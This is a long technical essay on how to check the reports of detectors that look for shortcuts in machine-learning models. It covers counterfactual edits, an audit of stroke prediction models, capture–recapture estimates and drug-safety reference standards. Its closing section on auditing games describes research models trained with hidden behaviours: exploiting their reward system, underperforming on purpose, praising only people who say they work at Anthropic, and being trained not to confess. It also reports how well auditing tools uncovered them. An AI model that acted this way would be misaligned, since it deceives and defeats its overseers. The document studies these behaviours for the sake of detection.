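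The reason is probably that the algorithms select errors. Suppose a model detects broccoli in 70% of all photographs that contain it and in 70% of the 200 that also contain pizza, so it misses the broccoli in 60 pizza photographs. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might return a slice with 18 of those 60 and two pizza photographs where the model succeeded. The model does no worse on pizza photographs than on others, but the slice makes it look as if it does, because every image shows pizza and the model is right on only 10% of them.

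People also described the same slice differently. Three students saw each slice, but all three gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. So the precision of a slice-discovery tool depends partly on who uses it.

The choice of photographs can distort this check. The model detected broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 that best matched the phrase "a photo of broccoli", probably because the search favoured clear views. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model detects broccoli less often in pizza photographs, and it detects 60% in those found by the same kind of search. That result would confirm the hypothesis if compared with 88%, but refute it if compared with 58%. Johnson and colleagues took both samples from searches so that they would share the bias towards clear views. Comparing with the rate for all photographs instead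 lowered the share of correct hypotheses but didn't change their main conclusions. They also appear to have searched the same pool of photographs that the slices came from, so some images that prompted a hypothesis could have helped to confirm it. A stricter check would exclude those images.

Even a correct hypothesis of this kind doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. The model might miss broccoli on pizza because the pieces are small or half covered by cheese. Testing whether the pizza itself affects the output requires changing the pizza while keeping the broccoli the same.

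### Swapping markers between COVID-19 X-rays

Counterfactual editing tests a reported shortcut by changing only the suspected feature. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used it to check what heat maps had suggested about their COVID-19 networks. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, and the style of these letters differed between the collection that supplied the COVID-19 images and the one that supplied the rest.

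The researchers swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image and rose by 13.85 for the second, a roughly million-fold increase in the odds. As a baseline, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the first image and four did on the second, so the *p*-values are about 0.001 (1/1,001) and 0.005 (5/1,001). Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57 (*p* = 0.005).

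These *p*-values compare patches within particular images. They show that the letters matter more than most other patches in those images, but not how many patients' predictions depend on the letters. Measuring that would require repeating the swap on a large random sample of X-rays.

### Why data from another hospital may not settle the question

Testing on outside data seems simpler than editing. The COVID-19 networks lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which suggests that they relied on something specific to the original collections. Further tests ruled out some other explanations. The loss persisted with simpler networks, and when an outside X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

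The performance that remained may not be due to medical signs. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and patients' positions differed in similar ways in both of the study's datasets. If 70% of the patients with COVID-19 and 40% of the others are men at both hospitals, a network that predicts COVID-19 from sex alone has an AUC of 0.65 at each, so external testing would find no loss. A fall in performance is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but a detector's report can still be correct when performance doesn't fall.

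### Testing the editing method

Swapping letters takes only cutting and pasting, but removing a pacemaker and its wires from a chest X-ray requires a generative model. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues add noise to an image and then gradually remove it, steering each step towards an image without the suspected feature. A mask limits the changes to a small area.

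To find out whether such edits measure reliance, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the feature. In the 50% version, the feature doesn't predict the label. They then added or removed the feature in new images and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability:

| Feature and label | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
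| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler marks, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile, age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes are larger where the correlation was stronger, as expected. But they aren't zero in the last column, where the classifiers had no reason to learn the shortcut. An evaluator who set the threshold at 0.10 would conclude that the balanced heart classifier relied on pacemakers.

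Much of that 0.12 probably comes from small side effects of editing, which push some predictions up and others down. These effects largely cancel if the evaluator averages the signed changes instead. For images that originally had a pacemaker, the average signed change was 0.40, 0.14 and −0.01 for the three classifiers, which separates the last two much more clearly.

The evaluator should still test both directions. With the 75% data, the average signed change was 0.01 for images that already had a chest drain and −0.10 for those that didn't. Testing only the removal of drains would have missed the second effect.

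### Edits that change more than one feature

An editor also learns from data, so it can pick up the same correlations as the model under test. In an example from *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an editor made young faces look older and put dark patches on some women's chins, because older men in its data more often had beards. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, either the wrinkles or the beard could be the cause. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) notes that text-guided edits often alter the background as well.

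One safeguard is to measure where the image changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automatically outlines the target object, aligns the two images, and requires many changed pixels inside the outline and few outside it. This would catch an altered background, but not an editor that removed a pacemaker and also shrank the part of the heart behind it. It also doesn't suit features that cover the whole image, such as scanner noise.

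*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) checks the content of the edit instead. The method adjusts one internal feature of an image encoder at a time and generates the corresponding picture. An edit counts as verified only if the classifier's decision changes and re-encoding the new picture shows that the intended feature moved in the right direction.

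They applied this to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. A feature automatically labelled "tracks" produced 40 verified changes of decision, and the researchers describe it as a newly discovered shortcut. When they compared the pictures before and after editing, they found that the feature was a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. The automatic check could not have revealed this because it tests only whether the intended feature changes, not whether everything else stays the same.

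Text edits have the same problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for attributes that affect a language model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. Another language model proposes the attributes and writes pairs of inputs that differ in each one. A separate quality check discarded 42% of the proposed attributes because the edits also changed something else. Those attributes remain untested, so an evaluator should count them separately instead of treating them as false reports.

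If a particular side effect seems likely, the evaluator can test it directly. One model in the study favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, which might have reflected a general preference for multilingual applicants. A follow-up test suggested that the model was also responding to ethnicity or culture. For the arthritis network, the evaluator could remove the tag once by painting over it and once by replacing it with a patch from an untagged image. If both edits have the same effect, a side effect of one of them is a less likely explanation.

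Before they edit anything, Ravuru and Srivastava screen features on real examples, which have no editing artefacts. However, real texts with and without a cue can differ in many other ways, so screening can't replace the edits.

### A blind audit of 32 stroke models

The fullest published check of a detector's individual reports is probably the one by Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models, which predicted either death or death-or-dependency within six months from 25 clinical variables. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in total. Each copy had one of three flaws:

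- It predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients.
- It reversed the effect of a known risk factor.
- It had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could only send the model data for invented patients and see the predictions. It had to list problems in a form that a program could check, and the researchers had fixed the rules for judging them before the first run.

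The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the auditor listed the planted flaw first.

The prompt named all three kinds of problem, though it didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. The auditor therefore knew what to look for, like an engineer who had been told to check for tags. A short script written to search for the same three kinds found all 24 flaws. The study doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told which kinds of flaw to look for.

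### How the threshold changed the precision

The auditor listed 1,132 problems, of which the program could check 1,089. A subgroup or step had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 to pass, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to have a negative average effect. Liu and Yang expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did. They then looked at why, and found that many of the failed reports described something that was present in the model:

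| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Failed but partly true | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 (41%) | 459 (50%) | 84 (9%) |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 (19%) | 29 (26%) | 62 (55%) |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 (62%) | 3 (5%) | 18 (33%) |
| All | 1,089 | 434 (40%) | 491 (45%) | 164 (15%) |

Of the 491 partly true reports, 412 described an effect that was real but too small to pass, and 79 described one that held only for some patients. Precision is 40% under the preset rule and 85% if every partly true report counts as correct.

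Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Nearly all the small effects were steps, with a median size of 0.15. For a patient with a 20% risk of death, a step of 0.15 raises the risk to 22.5%, while a planted step of 1.0 raises it to 40%. Someone who wants a faithful description of the model may care about the small step, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model probably doesn't. Liu and Yang chose the categories of partly true reports after seeing the results and set no minimum size, so of the two figures, the 40% deserves more weight as a test of the auditor.

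The overall figures also don't show how much reliability varied between kinds of report. Most of the reports were about steps, and two of the four model types make predictions that consist of many small steps. Reports of reversed risk factors were much less reliable, and the program found no trace of the problem for 55% of them.

The 434 passing reports include at least 69 that described a planted flaw, so precision for the other reports was at most 365/1,020, or 36%. On the eight models without a planted flaw, 21 of the 24 runs still listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those runs and was absent from the model in 11. A user therefore can't assume that the first item is serious, although it nearly always was when the model had a large flaw.

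### True of the model or true of patients

Liu and Yang also asked the auditor for relationships that a doctor would not expect. They merged its three runs on each clean model, which left 601 relationships. They tested these on patients who joined the trial later, and 68 (11%) held, compared with 20 of 348 random pairs of variables (6%). If the random pairs had no real relationships, only about 2.5% should have passed by chance, so the random baseline was more informative than the theoretical rate.

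Because models learn noise, a relationship can be in the model without being true of patients. An auditor that reports such a relationship has described the model correctly, so the 11% does not measure the auditor's precision. The models' strongest interactions, which the researchers calculated without the auditor, held in later patients only 10% of the time.

A relationship that holds in later patients can still be a shortcut. If a hospital kept using the same tag for its arthritis patients, the tag would still predict arthritis in next year's radiographs. To check a reported shortcut, the evaluator has to test the model, because data from new patients can only show how long the correlation lasts.

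### Checking many reports at once

If a detector makes 100 false reports and each has a 5% chance of passing the check, about five will pass. Arcuschin and colleagues guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of attributes tested. With 100 attributes, each would need a *p*-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. They accept that this strict threshold will miss some small but real effects. They also generated the attributes from only 30 inputs and tested each attribute on 766 to 2,500 inputs.

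A strict threshold makes sense when someone will act on each confirmed report. To estimate precision, the evaluator can instead correct the overall pass rate. Let *a* be the share of false reports that pass the check, *b* the share of true reports that pass, and $\pi$ the share of the detector's reports that are true. The share that passes is

$$c = \pi b + (1-\pi)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{c-a}{b-a}$$

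Suppose 40% of a detector's reports pass the check, as do 20% of random reports and 90% of reports about planted shortcuts. The estimated precision is (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%. This assumes that the random reports are all false and pass as often as the detector's false reports. The baseline in the slice-discovery study doesn't meet this condition, since students who looked at random errors could still form true hypotheses.

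Duplicates can distort precision too. Arcuschin and colleagues list six versions of gender bias in hiring, which differ in what the edit changes, such as a name or a pronoun. In the stroke study, 103 unexpected relationships also held in the training data, but only 66 were distinct. Suppose a detector reports one real shortcut in ten ways and makes ten false reports. Its precision is 50% if every report counts, but 1/11, or 9%, if the evaluator merges the duplicates. The evaluator should decide how to merge duplicates before checking any reports.

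### Who decides that a feature is a shortcut

These checks can show that a model relies on a feature, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether it should. Correlations are a poor substitute for that judgement. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a simple model of language to show that a feature can affect the correct label without correlating with it.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) relied on crowd workers to decide which features were spurious. For each of 1,160 features that an image network used, workers looked at example images and said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority chose one of the last two for 160 features, which the researchers classed as spurious. This rule is easy to apply, but it would count water behind a bird as spurious even for a user who wants to sort birds by habitat. It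 also doesn't work for features with no location in the image, such as a person's gender.

Medical images require more expertise, so DeGrave, Cai and colleagues combine generated images with the judgement of medical experts in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Bender and colleagues reduce the work by asking for one decision per feature instead of one per image, though for the railway cars the paper's first author made the decisions. An independent judge who didn't know which features the method had ranked highly would be more convincing.

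Brown and colleagues suggest counting the effect of a partly legitimate feature, such as age, as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They leave the user to define "considerably". To test this, they trained 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees. For detecting fluid around the lungs, networks that encoded age less tended to be fairer, as expected if age is a shortcut. For acne, they found no clear relationship (*p* = 0.07), although the networks encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages. The method requires retraining, so it doesn't test a deployed network.

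The evaluator should report one figure for reliance and another for impropriety, because they are separate questions. Suppose a detector reports ten features as shortcuts in the arthritis network, and edits confirm that the network relies on eight of them. Two radiologists agree that five of the eight are improper and one is legitimate, but disagree about the other two, both related to the patient's age. The detector's precision is 0.8 for reliance and between 0.5 and 0.7 for shortcuts, depending on which radiologist is right about age.

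## Estimating how many shortcuts a detector missed

A detector that reports one real shortcut and nothing else has a precision of 1.0, whether the model has no other shortcuts or fifty. Confirming its reports therefore gives no information about its sensitivity.

*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) shows how far precision and sensitivity can diverge. It tested whether language models could find security flaws in files with one to nine flaws each. On C files, Llama-3.3-70B's precision stayed above 0.99, but its sensitivity fell from 0.94 with one flaw per file to 0.46 with nine. Qwen2.5-32B's precision stayed at 1.00 while its sensitivity fell from 0.70 to 0.15. Someone who checked only the flaws these models reported would have rated them nearly perfect. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found the same drop in sensitivity in a collection of 20,000 files.

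A control signal that a detector's reports don't fully explain suggests that the detector missed something, but doesn't show how many shortcuts it missed. An evaluator can estimate the number by comparing two detectors, testing an old detector on shortcuts discovered later, or registering a detector's reports and waiting for failures.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If half the second sample is marked, the first sample probably included about half the population. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two detectors in place of two samples.

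Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the estimate for two people inspecting the same document for defects. For shortcuts, let $N$ be the number a model relies on, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that detectors A and B find any given one. On average, A finds $n_A = Np_A$ and B finds $n_B = Np_B$. If the detectors are independent, they have $m = Np_Ap_B$ in common. Multiplying the first two equations gives $n_An_B = N^2p_Ap_B = Nm$, so

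$$\hat N = \frac{n_A n_B}{m}$$

Suppose checks on the model confirm 12 shortcuts from detector A and 10 from detector B, including 6 that both found. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together the detectors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different shortcuts, so they missed about four. A found 6 of B's 10, which implies a sensitivity of 0.6, and B found 6 of A's 12, which implies 0.5.

The simple formula tends to overestimate the total when counts are small, and it is undefined when the overlap is zero. A common correction, Chapman's estimate, is $(n_A+1)(n_B+1)/(m+1) - 1$, which gives 19.4 here. The uncertainty matters much more than this correction. Even if the detectors are independent, an exact 95% interval for the total runs from 16 to 40, so they may have missed anywhere from 0 to 24 shortcuts.

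### Easy, hard and invisible shortcuts

Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because some shortcuts are easier for any detector to find. Suppose a model relies on 10 easy shortcuts, such as visible tags, and 40 hard ones. A finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, while B finds 70% and 7.5%. The average results are:

| Shortcuts | Number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
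|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 50 | 12 | 10 | 5.9 |

These are almost the same counts as before, so the estimate is again about 20, but the true total is 50. The detectors missed 34 shortcuts instead of four. The evaluator can't tell from the counts which situation applies.

When two detectors have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. Suppose there are 10 local shortcuts and 10 diffuse ones. Detector A finds 80% of the local ones and 20% of the diffuse ones, and detector B does the reverse. Each finds 10 shortcuts, and they have 3.2 in common on average, so the estimate is about 31 when the true total is 20.

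Mistakes in matching the reports also change the estimate. If A reports "hospital tag" and B reports "white letters in the corner", an evaluator may not realise that these are the same shortcut. The overlap in the original example would then fall from 6 to 5, and the estimate would rise to 24.

False reports inflate the estimate too. If A made three false reports and the evaluator didn't check them, the estimate would be 15 × 10/6 = 25. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a large computer-checked proof, where they could list nearly every use of one statement by another. They compared that list with the results of a text search that had a precision of 81.8%. The capture–recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which is one divided by the precision. They point out that this ratio follows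 from the algebra whenever one of the lists is complete.

The calculation leaves out shortcuts that neither detector can represent. If both detectors describe shortcuts in words, they will probably miss a pattern of scanner noise that has no name. The model could rely on twenty such patterns or none, and the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6. Adding a third detector that also describes shortcuts in words wouldn't fix this.

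### How well capture–recapture has worked elsewhere

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. In most evaluations, the researchers already knew the defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared the estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates were usually too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

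They recommend the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest version takes the number of different defects found and adds $(k-1)/k$ times the number that only one of the $k$ inspectors found. In the shortcut example, only one detector found 10 of the 16 shortcuts, so the jackknife estimate is 16 + 10/2 = 21. That is no better if the true total is 50. The jackknife's allowance for hard-to-find shortcuts doesn't help much when there are only two detectors.

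Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used documents with no seeded defects. The capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects were too low after one inspection and too high after two. They were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, which is a less demanding use than measuring sensitivity. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field's first decade in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found many evaluations of the method but called for more experience of using it in practice.

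With three or more detectors, an evaluator can allow for some dependence between them. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in Gaza from incomplete lists, explains that the usual models let pairs of lists overlap more or less than chance would predict. These models must still assume that there is no interaction among all the lists at once. That assumption may well fail if every detector is good at finding visible tags.

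The method has had few uses in machine learning, all recent. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites one study that estimated how complete a security audit by a language model was and another that counted wrong labels in a dataset. The second study's intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count. None of the applications Theodoro lists concerns shortcuts.

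Theodoro used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from their logs. In the main experiment, two kinds of log lost records when the programs that relayed them failed at the same time. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs when the analysis also included a record of the system's final state. With only the two kinds of log, it did so in 10. The estimates from the logs alone probably failed because both kinds tended to lose the same actions, while the final state came from a different source.

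For shortcuts, this suggests pairing detectors that work differently, such as one that clusters heat maps and one that edits images, instead of two versions of the same method. But a third source doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that the final state couldn't reveal. The intervals then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time. They were barely wider than before, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that the assumptions hold.

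### Side effects that were not yet on the label

Drug-safety researchers test methods for finding unknown side effects by applying them to old data and checking whether they would have flagged a side effect before the drug's label listed it. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) built a collection of dated test cases for this purpose in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*.

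The researchers started with 975 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made to drug labels in 2013. They used ten rules to exclude cases that weren't really new or were unsuitable for testing, such as side effects already listed on an earlier label or observed in trials before approval. This left 91 changes, which became 62 positive cases after the researchers standardised the names of drugs and side effects.

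They also created 75 negative controls by randomly pairing drugs and side effects from the positive cases, then checking that the drug's label didn't list the side effect. Each drug and side effect appeared about equally often in the positive and negative cases, so a method couldn't do well just by flagging certain drugs or common side effects. The complete set covers 44 drugs and 38 side effects.

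The researchers used it to test a standard FDA algorithm on the agency's database of suspected side effects. The AUC was 0.81 with reports up to the third quarter of 2013, 0.77 with reports up to the end of 2011, and 0.70 with reports up to the end of 2007. Testing on all the data would have overstated how well the algorithm gives early warning.

Using recent discoveries can also change which method looks best. An earlier study of well-known side effects counted a pair as a signal if at least three medical articles mentioned it. For the new side effects, a threshold of one article did better, with an F1 score of 0.65 compared with 0.34. A detector tuned on famous shortcuts could similarly do poorly on new ones, because plenty of evidence about the famous ones already exists.

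The dates and the labels are both imperfect, because the FDA may have started investigating a side effect up to two years before changing the label, and a label change requires reasonable evidence of causation but not proof. The FDA also uses reports of suspected side effects as evidence for label changes, so testing an algorithm on those reports is partly circular.

In *Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about a method that compares each patient with themselves. It checks whether a health problem is more common in the 30 days after an antibiotic prescription than at other times. They used records from British family doctors, with 104 positive cases from current drug labels and 58 negative controls.

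In data from 2017 and 2018, the method had sensitivity of 0.57 and specificity of 0.77 for pairs with enough data. For all pairs with any recorded events, sensitivity was 0.31. The rule for "enough data" partly explains the difference, because it dropped negative results with wide intervals but kept positive results with as few as five events after a prescription.

The researchers then ran the method on data from 1997 and 1998. It flagged 14 positive cases with enough data, 5 of which weren't on the labels at the time. This is some evidence of early detection, but two of the five were pneumonia after azithromycin and cellulitis after clarithromycin. Doctors prescribe these antibiotics for such infections, and Coste and colleagues say that an excess of pneumonia after antibiotics is probably due to the infection being treated. The method may therefore have matched a later label for the wrong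 reason. Calculating its sensitivity to unknown side effects would also require counting the later label additions it missed.

### Applying the test to shortcuts

An evaluator can use the same design for a shortcut that has since become known:

1. Find the earliest date when anyone publicly described the shortcut.
2. Choose a model, a detector and settings from before that date.
3. Run the detector on every class the model recognises, so that nobody has told it where to look.
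4. Compare its reports with the shortcut, using a matching rule fixed in advance.
5. Repeat this for other shortcuts, and include negative controls that pair similar features with classes where edits show no reliance.

A good candidate is the watermark shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that researchers use to train and test image networks. Many training photographs of cartons have Chinese text across the centre, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark. Li and colleagues report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that ResNet-50, a standard image network, had 48% accuracy on those cartons, compared with 76% across all classes.

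To test whether networks relied on watermarks, researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its accuracy across all classes fell by 26.7 points. Every network tested did better on cartons with the watermark, by an average of 26.7 points. Even versions of CLIP not trained on ImageNet improved by 12 to 16 points, perhaps because web photographs of cartons often have such watermarks.

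A slice-discovery method that used only the validation photographs could have flagged cartons as a weak class, but it couldn't have revealed the watermark. A method that examined the training photographs would have had a better chance of revealing it.

A cutoff before December 2019 is safer than one in 2022, the date implied by Li and colleagues' claim that they discovered this shortcut. Anders, Weber and colleagues had already described it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), in a version dated December 2020. They used spectral relevance analysis, which clusters heat maps, on a network called VGG16 and found a group of carton images where the maps highlighted the Chinese text. *DORA* (2022) also found internal features of another network that responded to Chinese watermarks. An evaluator who used the 2022 date would therefore count the watermark as unknown after researchers had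 published it.

This history is good evidence that spectral relevance analysis can find an unsuspected natural shortcut. Li and colleagues' later experiment confirmed that many networks rely on the watermark. However, an evaluator can't fairly use the watermark to estimate the method's sensitivity, since it is on the list of known shortcuts partly because the method found it. The evaluator should instead use shortcuts that other methods or people discovered.

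The answer key also has to cover classes other than cartons. *DORA* linked the watermark features to several other classes, including aprons, brooms and monitors. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traced a watermark in photographs of safes to other classes. A matching rule that accepted only "watermark on cartons" could count correct reports about these classes as false.

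A single shortcut shows only whether the detector found that one. If a frozen detector reported 6 of 10 shortcuts that became known later, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%. A precise estimate requires dozens of cases, which may be hard to find. Harpaz and colleagues started from an official list of 975 dated label changes. No similar list of shortcuts exists, and even a long one would include only shortcuts that someone had discovered.

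### Detectors whose language model has read the answer

A detector that uses a recent language model may report the watermark from memory instead of from evidence about the network. The same problem affects research on software security. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) acknowledges that some of the vulnerabilities in its test set were disclosed before its language model's training cutoff.

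The evaluator can test the current detector on shortcuts discovered after its language model's training data ends. This is better than using an older language model, which would probably be less capable, so the result wouldn't apply to the current detector.

Asking the language model for likely shortcuts without giving it access to the network also helps. If it lists watermarks on cartons, finding the watermark is not a discovery, although the detector may still deserve credit for confirming it. The evaluator could also train a second network on carton photographs with the watermarks removed. If the detector reports the watermark for both networks, it is relying on the language model's training data. If it reports the watermark only for the original network, the report depends on the network, but the idea to test for watermarks may still have come from the training data.

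People can have the same advantage. Someone who has read about ImageNet's watermarks will recognise one in a heat map more easily, so whoever interprets an old detector's output should not know about the shortcut.

### Registering reports before deployment

A prospective test avoids the problem of memory, because nobody knows the answers yet. Before a hospital starts using the arthritis network, the evaluator runs the detector and registers its reports with a date. The registration should specify the network version, the features reported, the rule for matching those features to later failures, and the length of the follow-up. Theodoro's study had similar safeguards, including a registered estimator and a success criterion fixed before the runs.

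During the follow-up, a separate team identifies the shortcuts responsible for the network's errors. This team shouldn't see the registered reports. If it finds 10 shortcuts and the detector had reported 6 of them, the detector's estimated sensitivity is 0.6.

This is the same calculation as in capture–recapture, with the hospital's investigation in place of detector B. It also has the same weakness. If visible tags are easier for both the detector and the investigators to find, the estimate will be too high.

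The hospital will probably want to fix any serious shortcut before it uses the network, but this would distort the estimate of how many the detector missed. Suppose the detector reports 10 of 20 shortcuts and the developers remove all 10. Every shortcut that causes a failure later will be one the detector missed, so the detector's sensitivity will appear to be zero. To avoid this, the hospital could also run the original network on the same patients without showing its predictions to doctors. Errors caused by any of the 20 shortcuts could then be recorded without affecting anyone's treatment.

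### Failures that nobody looks for

A prospective test counts only the failures that people notice. If investigators know about the registered reports, they will find those shortcuts more often. Let $s$ be the detector's true sensitivity, $d_R$ the probability that investigators find a shortcut it reported, and $d_U$ the probability that they find one it didn't report. The apparent sensitivity is on average about

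$$\frac{s\,d_R}{s\,d_R + (1-s)\,d_U}$$

Suppose a network has 20 shortcuts and the detector reported 10 of them, so its true sensitivity is $s = 0.5$. Investigators who look for the reported features find 9 of those 10, but only 2 of the other 10. The apparent sensitivity is 9/11, or 82%. If the investigators didn't know about the reports and found 4 in each group, the estimate would be 4/8, or 50%, which is correct.

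Drug-safety data show how much can remain unexamined. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment*, combined 1,344 drugs with 4,485 possible reactions, giving 6,027,840 pairs. The largest existing source they used listed 140,230 pairs as side effects and left the other 97.7% unknown. Treating all the unknown pairs as safe would mean counting correct reports of undiscovered side effects as false alarms. Similarly, a shortcut that a detector reports may be real even if no later failure confirms it.

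Some errors are also less likely to be discovered. If the arthritis network wrongly flags a healthy knee, a doctor may examine the patient and notice the mistake, but a patient whose arthritis it misses because the hospital tag is absent may go home without further tests. A detector that mostly found shortcuts behind false alarms would then appear more sensitive than it is.

Hospitals can reduce this bias by fully checking a random sample of patients, including those for whom the network gave a confident and unsurprising answer. If a shortcut causes errors in 1% of patients, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those patients. Investigators can't identify the cause from a single error, so they would need a larger sample to see what the errors have in common.

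Evaluators can also examine cases where the detector reported nothing. Anders and colleagues looked for possible artefacts in the 20 ImageNet classes that their method scored highest, the 20 it scored lowest and 63 chosen at random. They found some even in the lowest-scoring classes, which they would have missed if they had checked only the highest-scoring ones.

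## Validating detectors on deployed language models

Many of the tests described so far require training data, internal activity or a retrained copy of the model. An evaluator of a deployed language model can often only send it text and read the replies, and so cannot use heat maps, influence functions or retrained null cases. The evaluator can still edit prompts and compare the replies, as Liu and Yang's auditor did with invented stroke patients.

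The evaluator usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on, so they can't calculate whether the data contained a shortcut or rule out that it contained the test questions. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name. If the evaluator runs the detector in March and checks its reports in May, a failed check could mean that the report was wrong or that the model has changed since March. Running the detector and the checks at the same time avoids most of this problem. Sending the same prompts every week, several times each, would reveal many later changes to the model.

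Replies are open-ended, so evaluators have to turn them into scores. They often use a second language model as the judge, and it can have shortcuts of its own. Suppose a detector reports that a chatbot gives worse career advice to people with foreign names. If the judge's input includes the names, its scores may differ even when the advice is equally good, so the evaluator should remove the names first.

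A language model also performs many tasks rather than predicting a single label, so a detector's report has to name the task as well as the feature. For example, a student's name is irrelevant to an essay's grade, but the same model may need it to address the feedback to the student.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that inspecting the model's internal features helped. Auditors with query-only access cannot do this, and in a later game such access was not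 enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

People can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained versions of a language model to have one of 14 behaviours each, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each version not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

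| Tools | Access required | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Messages | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | Raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | Control of how the reply starts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

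The first row is closest to what an ordinary customer could do. The next three tools don't require the model's weights, but they do require more access than a chat window provides. Steering made the agent less successful, partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

The averages combine models with very different success rates. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker method to discourage confessing, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

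Many of the behaviours are broader than shortcuts, but the model comes close to using one when it gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat. Automated sampling of user messages, which makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

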